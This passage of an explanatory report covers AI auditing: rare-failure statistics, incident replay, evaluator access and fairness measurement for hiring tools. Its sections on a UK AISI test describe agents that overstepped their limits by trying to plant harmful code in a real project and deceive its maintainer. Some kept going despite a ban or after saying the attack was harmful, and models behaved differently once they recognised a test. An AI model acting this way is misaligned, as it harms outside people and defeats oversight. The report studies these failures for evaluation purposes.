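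Testers who have access only to a finished model also cannot examine the company's own procedures. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on matters such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model, and that some arise inside the developer long before release. Apollo would benefit from wider access, but its point about monitoring also applies to products already on sale. For example, testing the pharmacy's chatbot would not reveal whether anyone reads complaints about it.

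### When a test finds no failures

A system that passes every trial in a test may still fail many times in use. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p to find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result. The answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Under this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

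After 30,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000. A system used 100 million times could therefore still fail 10,000 times. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need 3 million trials without a failure. If an expert spent two minutes grading each answer, the grading would take 100,000 hours.

A tester can sometimes set a lower limit on the failure rate by concentrating trials on the dangerous part of a system's work. Suppose only 1% of conversations concern combining medicines, and the failure cannot happen in the other 99%. If the tester spends all 30,000 trials on that 1%, the limit is one in 10,000 for those conversations and one in a million overall, or 100 failures in 100 million conversations. The overall limit holds only if the tester is right that the failure cannot happen in the other 99%.

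The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 questions asked 100 times each. If a few questions always cause the failure and the rest never do, the repetitions add no information, so the tester effectively has 300 trials and the limit is 1% rather than 0.01%. Trials can also affect one another. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing AI agents on a computer security exercise when one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, later agents found and used them, so their runs were not independent.

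The trials must also resemble real use. A person who wants a forbidden answer keeps rephrasing the request until one version works, so testing a random sample of ordinary questions provides little evidence about the failure rate under deliberate attack. If graders notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 6/n. And if a developer fixes each failure it finds and reruns the same questions until none fails, the final result provides little evidence about how the model will handle new questions.

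### Replaying an incident

Testing a system on many cases estimates how often something happens. To learn why it happened once, an investigator can restore the system to the moment before the event, change one fact and run it again. In the pharmacy case, the investigator might replay the conversation repeatedly with the drug database reconnected. If the dangerous answer disappears in nearly every repetition, the missing database probably helped cause it. Investigators can restart an AI model from the same point as often as they like, which they cannot do with a human pilot after an accident.

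UK AISI used a form of replay to investigate its July test, which it had run 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The 95% interval would be roughly 11% to 35% if the runs had been independent.

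Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. When a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, software condenses the earlier work into a summary. The UK AISI team took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated every response from the internet, so nothing reached a real person. In separate runs, the team asked the model directly whether the attack was within its task and whether it would hurt anyone.

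With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The team then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Of the six other models in the comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm.

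Most of this replay changed several facts at once. Järviniemi and colleagues chose the additions at random and averaged the results, and those averages don't isolate the effect of any single fact. They came closest to testing a single fact when they added the ban to a summary that already contained the other 16 edits. The ban prevented most attacks, whereas the evidence about harm had no visible effect. But three attacks in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 30%. Operators would also normally put a ban in the original instructions, where a model might obey it more reliably than in a summary halfway through.

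The replay began when Mythos 5 was already about to act, so it cannot show how often a model reaches that point. To measure that, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often models tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs, and two never did. Each exercise began with a record of failed attempts, to put the model in a position like the one in July. The 60% is therefore a rate under that kind of pressure, not an estimate for ordinary use.

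The evidence about causes is weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they lacked the training records to check, and much of their analysis relies on the models' own reasoning and answers. They also tested only security exercises. Investigators can be more confident that asking a model whether an action would be wrong does not show whether the model will take it.

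### How a test can mislead

A model that recognises it is in a test may behave differently than it would in real use. It may take more risks because it treats its surroundings as simulated, so that the test overstates the danger, or it may behave better because it recognises that its conduct is being tested, so that the test understates it. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its own actions as fabricated in 89% of the 100-exercise runs. Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their analysis of the replay for a similar reason.

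Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in those exercises, but they also recognised the test more often, and the UK AISI team could not tell whether that recognition explained the improvement. Models also do not always mention that they suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, but in 45% it gave that as the purpose when the team later asked what the exercise was for. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

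*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The essay criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Evaluators with access to the model's internal activity can estimate this by suppressing the signal linked to being tested and running the test again. Those without it can use conversations from real logs, which contain fewer clues that they are part of a test.

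Testers sometimes switch off safeguards. In July, to find out the most that the models could do, UK AISI allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. The results do not show the risk to customers who use the product with its filters on. Running the same tests with and without the filters would show how much protection they provide. A badly designed test can also cause some of the behaviour it records. UK AISI found that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve by legitimate means, although agents also overstepped their limits in runs with correct instructions.

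Even a sound result can go out of date without the tester noticing, because a developer may change a model or its filters while the product keeps the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart on the same questions about prime numbers, and found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Those versions carried dates, but a customer using the public website might not have noticed the change. A tester can ask a small fixed set of questions every day and investigate if the answers shift. This check may miss small changes, so a regulator should also ask the company for its record of updates.

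Laboratory tests also leave out much of what surrounds a real product. A tester who sends the pharmacy's chatbot single questions would miss an error that appears only after 20 messages, when the model no longer takes the first medicine into account.

### Researchers who test without permission

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but doing so can break the company's rules. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and the tests most likely to expose a dangerous failure often do just that. The company can close the researcher's account, which may end the project, and in some cases could sue.

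American law gives such researchers only partial protection. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and companies can also sue under it. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it covers testing for security flaws, which may not include testing whether a system gives dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on harmful AI outputs from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

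*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws that outsiders find. Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and file a standard report that identifies the system version and describes the flaw in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules (a "safe harbour"). A shared coordination centre would send each report to every company it might concern, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

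Software companies have handled security holes in a similar way for years. The proposal would also provide a central body to receive reports about AI behaviour, which Rao and colleagues looked for and did not find. Its weakness is that a developer watching its traffic may be unable to tell a researcher from an attacker, since both send the same requests. Registering researchers in advance would help, but it would also let a company turn away its critics. A safe harbour that depends on researchers' conduct rather than the company's approval avoids this, though a researcher may then have to prove good faith after losing an account. No safe harbour would give researchers access to logs or internal documents.

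### Evaluators whom companies invite in

A company can give evaluators it chooses much more access than the public gets, but it then sets the terms of that access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm in July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

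Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Reading passages missing from the public version was enough to make them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, even though they could not check the company's evidence themselves.

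By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had announced a closer arrangement with METR. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and confidential legal advice, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks must accept their examiners, while Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily.

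METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, showed how much redactions can matter even when the evaluator has deep access. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator can publish an unwelcome judgment under such terms, but readers have to take much of the reasoning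 on trust.

OpenAI's programme began with less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks to examine a handful of models and selected internal tests of deception and similar conduct. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and send an unredacted version of its report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

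Apollo has a longer assignment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the "employee-level access" promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the same gap, and Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

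The restrictions on employees' statements matter because staff often know things that aren't in the documents. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a month and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined, but it needs another source to report the detail itself. All these arrangements also focus on models in training or inside the developer, so they would reveal little about the pharmacy's customers.

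### Powers to demand access

EU officials can examine a general-purpose AI model without an invitation from its provider. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check its compliance with the law. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model itself if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a developer interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers have applied since August 2026. A company that refuses access, or answers an Article 91 request with false or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever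 is higher.

In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies can be fined for false answers to formal requests under Article 91, but not for false answers in informal correspondence.

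A company can answer the questions about numbers and places from its records. The question about monitoring is harder, because the Commission would have to judge the company's answer, and perhaps test a model, to know whether it was right. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

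Compulsory powers let officials choose the question and insist on an answer, even from a company that would never invite an evaluator in, but officials have to know what to ask for. METR's team at Anthropic can hear about an unexpected problem from the staff they work alongside, whereas a company facing a fine is likely to send every answer through its lawyers. The two kinds of access can support each other. If an embedded evaluator reports that a company refused to release evidence about its monitoring, the Commission has a specific document to demand.

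The powers in Articles 91 and 92 apply only to providers of general-purpose models. In the pharmacy case, the Commission could examine the model beneath the chatbot, but it would need other powers to obtain the pharmacy's instructions, filters and complaints. If the Commission evaluates a model and finds a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows it to require the provider to reduce the risk and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. American consumer protection agencies can also compel documents from AI companies. METR, Apollo and Transluce can only publish what they find, within the terms they accepted.

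## Measuring discrimination in automated decisions

An investigator measures discrimination by comparing groups of people rather than judging one answer at a time. The investigator first defines the decision and the people it covers, and finds out or estimates which group each person belongs to. The investigator then calculates how often each group gets the favourable decision and tests whether chance could explain the difference. If chance is unlikely to explain it, the investigator looks for the cause, and then for another way of making the decision that works equally well and reduces the difference.

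A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The supermarket chain interviewed 30% of men and 18% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.60. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted guidelines that include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower rate for one group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US employment discrimination law. Its *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes the rule as a way to keep officials' attention on serious gaps, not as a legal definition.

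### The decision and the pool

The favourable decision can be an interview, a job offer or a score above a cut-off. The EEOC starts with the whole hiring process for one job and examines the individual steps if the whole process shows a gap between groups. An investigator studying the software also needs the rates of favourable decisions at the screening step, because recruiters may later offset or add to a gap the software created.

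An audit can miss a problem if it uses the wrong cut-off score, because the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's can change with the cut-off. Suppose both groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer interviews the top half of group A, 42% of group B also qualify and the ratio is 0.84. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of group A, about 3.25% of group B qualify and the ratio is 0.65.

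The pool should contain everyone the employer considered for that job in a set period, ideally under one version of the software. The EEOC leaves out people who withdrew. People who never applied don't appear either, so the ratio can be a perfect 1.0 at a company whose advertisements discourage one group from applying. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), officials may treat a smaller gap as adverse impact in that situation. The guidelines also cover the reverse problem, in which a special recruiting drive brings in unusual applicants from one group and lowers that group's rate.

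### Why the four-fifths rule and a significance test can disagree

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap. A significance test measures how surprising the gap would be if both groups really had the same chance. For two selection rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. By convention a z of 1.96 or more is significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

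| Employer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional chain | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 92 of 400 (23%) | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Small firm | 30 of 100 (30%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 0.75 | 0.39 to 1.43 | 0.9 |
| National job site | 30,000 of 100,000 (30%) | 28,000 of 100,000 (28%) | 0.93 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 9.9 |

At the regional chain, the combined rate is 392 of 1,400, or 28%. The formula's denominator is 0.0266, and dividing the gap of 0.07 by it gives 2.6. An investigator has good reason to continue, because the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the interval, however, the true ratio could still be somewhat above 0.8.

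The small firm has a lower ratio, but chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. If the firm had selected one more person from group B and one fewer from group A, the ratio would have been 0.86. The EEOC tells officials not to assume adverse impact from numbers like these without other evidence, such as the firm's record over a longer period. But the result does not rule out adverse impact either, because with the same rates and ten times as many applicants, z would be 2.8. The EEOC says it relies mainly on the ratio because a significance test often fails to confirm a large, real difference when few people apply.

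Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap on the national job site, and equal treatment would have meant 2,000 more selections for group B, but the four-fifths rule does not flag it. Under the guidelines, a gap that passes this rule can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", though they set no number for practical significance.

A high ratio of selection rates can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of others. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. When most people pass, the investigator should also compare rejection rates.

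Small samples can easily produce impact ratios below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, calculated 34 impact ratios from tests with 24 invented profiles, and one of them was 0.774. That gap remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the study treats it as a screening result, not a finding about any product in use. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that a fixed threshold also gives employers and developers a strong incentive to aim for 0.8, and a tool tuned to score 0.81 is hardly fairer than one that scores 0.79.

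The rule's official status is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind them in a final rule projected for November 2026, and separately proposed to end employers' duty to keep selection records by race and sex. The statute behind the guidelines has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it. Losing the records could harm measurement more than losing the rule, because anyone can still calculate the ratio without the rule, but only if the employer kept the data.

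### How pooled figures hide harm

Suppose two employers use the same software, and an auditor combines their figures.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Group B's rate divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Employer 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 336 of 800 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 364 of 1,000 (36.4%) | 1.30 |

Each employer selects group B at 70% of group A's rate, yet the pooled figures favour group B because most of group B applied to Employer 2, which selects a far larger share of each group. Group A's pooled selection rate is 0.77 times group B's, so an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the combined data would wrongly conclude that the software harms group A rather than group B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

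An auditor who wants one overall figure can add up group B's shortfalls at the two employers. Employer 1 selects 18.8% of all its applicants, and at that rate group B would have had about 38 selections instead of 28. Employer 2 selects 45.6%, which would have given group B 365 selections instead of 336. Group B is therefore about 38 selections short in total, and a test based on the same comparison gives a z of 4.8.

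Overall figures have also masked disparities in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used software from pymetrics. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model either recommended them or did not. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, comfortably above 0.8. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

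An auditor who separately tests 1,000 fair positions at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions flagged, which cut the share of positions flagged for Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They also dropped positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. A regulator looking for a place to start might reasonably use the uncorrected list, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to some further checking.

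Combining subgroups can hide harm, just as combining employers can. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 White men, 20 of 100 White women, 20 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women have the same overall rate of 30%, and so do Black and White applicants, but the tool selects White women and Black men half as often as White men and Black women. The EEOC does not require employers to compare subgroups because it reasons that a neutral procedure with no gap by race or sex is unlikely to have one between subgroups. Since software can combine dozens of inputs, checking for subgroup gaps is safer than assuming there are none, and it takes little work.

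Even calculating a separate ratio for every job doesn't measure how one person fares across many jobs. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them, and at every number of applications, total rejection was more common than if the decisions had been independent. Using simulated applications, Bommasani and colleagues estimated that people would have to apply to 25 positions, rather than ten, to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%. Some of the people affected may not belong to any legally protected group, so comparing group rates would not identify them.

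### When the group data are missing

All of these calculations require the investigator to know which group each person belongs to, and that information is often missing. About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined 116 published audits of hiring tools and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

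One response to missing demographic data is to calculate how wrong the impact ratio could be. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom were successful, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). At the regional chain, 92 of 400 known members of group B were successful. If another 100 applicants had not stated their group, group B's rate could be anywhere from 18.4% to 38.4%, and its ratio to group A's 30% anywhere from 0.61 to 1.28. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios they could examine might be below 0.8. They accept that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing applicants. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

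An auditor with access to the employer's records can narrow the range, because the employer knows the outcome for every applicant, even those whose group it does not know. Suppose 28 of the 100 applicants whose group is unknown were successful. The worst case for group B is that all 72 rejected applicants belong to it and the 28 successful ones belong to group A. The best case is the reverse. The ratio then lies between 0.61 and 1.00, which rules out a substantial advantage for group B but not the possibility that there is no gap.

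The alternative is to estimate group membership. For race, a common American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname with figures on where each racial group lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 70% of the people with an applicant's surname are White and 30% are Black, and a Black person is five times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying each share by the relative likelihood gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for Black, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 1.5/(0.7 + 1.5), or 68%. Investigators can estimate sex from first names in a similar way.

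The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group. It works poorly for groups that share surnames and live in the same areas, and marriage or adoption can give a person a misleading surname. Even random errors make the measured disparity smaller. If the true rates are 30% and 21% in two groups of equal size, the ratio is 0.70. If the method assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates become 28.2% and 22.8%, and the ratio rises to 0.81.

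Errors that are related to the decision can exaggerate a gap instead. An estimate based partly on addresses classifies more residents of a mostly Black neighbourhood as Black, whatever their race. If the hiring tool also penalises long commutes from that neighbourhood, the measured gap may be larger than the real one. An investigator can count the applicant above as 0.68 of a Black applicant and 0.32 of a White one, rather than as certainly Black, but this does not remove these errors. The best check is to run the estimate on applicants who stated their race and compare the ratio based on estimated race with the ratio based on stated race. However, people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

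### Finding the cause

After finding a gap between groups that chance is unlikely to explain, an investigator looks for the step or input that produces it. If the software ranks applicants and recruiters then read the top half, the investigator can compare the groups' pass rates at each step to see where they diverge. To test an input to the software, the investigator can change it, score everyone again and see how much the gap shrinks.

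Suppose 500 of the 1,000 women who applied to the supermarket chain had a career gap, but only 100 of the 1,000 men did. The software passed 33% of the people without a gap and 3% of those with one, regardless of sex. That gives 297 + 3 = 300 successful men and 165 + 15 = 180 successful women, the same figures the agency found.

The chain might argue that the difference is innocent because the software treats men and women with the same record identically. A statistical model that adjusts for career gaps would indeed find no remaining difference between the sexes. But this doesn't show that the tool is fair, because the rule about career gaps is what puts women at a disadvantage. The chain still has to show that a year out of work helps predict how well someone will do the job in a shop. An investigator should therefore be wary of an analysis that controls for the software's own inputs. Adjusting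 for a qualification that the job clearly needs, such as a driving licence for a driver, is much easier to defend.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers can usually build several models that predict about equally well but select different people. They first choose a measure of how well the tool does its job. They then build candidate models by removing or redefining inputs, predicting a different outcome, changing the training data, or adding a penalty for group gaps during training. They compare the models' accuracy and impact ratios on data they did not use to build them. Suppose the supermarket's software company produces these models, each of which sends 480 of the 2,000 applicants to interview.

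| Candidate | Interviewees whom recruiters judged suitable | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current formula | 60% | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |
| Half the penalty for career gaps | 60% | 28% | 20% | 0.71 |
| No penalty for career gaps | 59% | 26% | 22% | 0.85 |
| No penalty, and no use of past job titles | 51% | 25% | 23% | 0.92 |

Removing the penalty lowers accuracy by one percentage point, or about five interviewees, which is well within sampling error. Dropping job titles as well lowers it by nine points, which the chain would notice. The third formula is the obvious choice. If the company has tried hundreds of formulas, however, the best one probably did well partly by luck, so the company should test it again on new applicants before relying on it. Each candidate formula applies to all applicants in the same way, because American law forbids employers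 to set different cut-off scores by race or sex.

The accuracy figures are hard to estimate because the chain knows whether applicants were suitable only if it interviewed them, and the current formula turned away most applicants with career gaps. The chain's records therefore contain very little about how such people perform, and a comparison that uses only those records may favour the current formula. The chain could interview a random sample of people with low scores to get the missing results. Recruiters' judgments may also be biased, so performance after six months in the job would be a better but slower measure.

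The law partly determines how much less accurate an alternative may be. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer should use the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid", and should look for such alternatives when it checks that its own procedure predicts job performance. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argues that plaintiffs must show an alternative that would be equally effective. The difference between 60% and 59% might matter more under that standard.

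Outsiders can rarely do this search. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether fairer models were available for the positions they flagged, because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models. An agency with compulsory powers can demand a company's training data, its code and the results of any candidate models it built and rejected, which can show that the company already had a fairer version.

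### Error rates, calibration and why they conflict

A selection rate does not account for who was suitable. Other measures compare the tool's decisions with what later happened. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) subtracts one group's true-positive rate, the share of suitable people whom the tool selects, from another's. An auditor can also compare false-positive rates, the share of unsuitable people whom the tool selects. Calibration concerns whether a score means the same thing in every group. If a tool is calibrated, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is the share of selected people who turn out to be suitable.

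These measures can't all be equal when the groups' underlying rates differ. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with 500 suitable people in A and 200 in B. The tool selects 400 suitable and 100 unsuitable people from group A. The table shows three ways it could select from group B.

| What the tool equalises | Selected from B | Suitable people selected (A, B) | Unsuitable people selected (A, B) | Selected people who are suitable (A, B) | Impact ratio |
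|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 320 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 0.64 |
| Reliability of a selection | 200 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 0.40 |
| Selection rates | 500 | 80%, 100% | 20%, 37.5% | 80%, 40% | 1.00 |

The reason is the base-rate problem, which also makes most safety alerts false when real harm is rare. The same formula, sb / (sb + f(1 − b)), now gives the share of selections that are correct, where b is the share of a group that is suitable, and s and f are the shares of suitable and unsuitable people selected. If s and f are equal for both groups but b differs, the share of correct selections must differ too, unless the tool never selects an unsuitable person. The selection rate, sb + f(1 − b), also differs, unless the tool selects suitable and unsuitable people equally often, which makes it useless. The last row of the table assumes the most favourable case,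 in which the tool finds every suitable person in group B.

Software that makes fewer errors can reduce the conflict between measures, but people still have to choose which measure comes first. A suitable applicant from group B may care most about the true-positive rate, while an employer may care most about whether a high score means the same thing for everyone. American hiring law begins with selection rates and considers accuracy when the employer justifies the tool. This order is practical because selection rates can be calculated without knowing who was suitable. Calculating error rates requires that information, which employers and lenders mostly lack for the people they rejected. The recorded rates of suitability may also be wrong. If supervisors in group A mark down good workers from group B, the records will understate how many people in group B are suitable, and a tool that looks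 well calibrated will reproduce the supervisors' bias.

### Matched applications

Outsiders without access to an employer's records can test for discrimination by sending pairs of applications that differ in only one respect, such as the name. If the replies consistently differ, that feature must be the cause. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The gap in callback rates was only about 3.2 percentage points, because few applicants in either group got a call. A percentage-point gap and an impact ratio can therefore give very different impressions of the same result.

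In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues give a figure of 1.6 points for the same experiment, after adjusting for employer and job type.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the pairs in which the two applications got different answers. If b pairs favour one name and c pairs favour the other, the test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Detecting small effects takes many pairs. If 6% of pairs get different answers and the gap between the names is two percentage points, a tester needs roughly 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

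Testers also need a control, since a tool may react to any change. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) measured how often nine altered variants stayed in the top ten candidates for five jobs, and found rates of 84% to 92%. The study compared them with the original version, which by definition stayed in the top ten every time. Some of the drop could therefore come from unstable rankings rather than bias. A tester can check by including a harmless edit, such as a different phone number, and measuring how many applicants it pushes out of the top ten.

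### Language models in matched-application studies

Gao and colleagues used this method on 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model answered yes or no to giving each candidate a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points: it passed only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. In 48,048 pairs that compared men with women, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

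The sample is large enough that most of these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The claim that bias has reversed between generations of models is weaker, because the study included only one older model. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training changed the models' behaviour, but they did not test this. They also used one fixed prompt. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about the employer produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, even when the prompt warned against bias.

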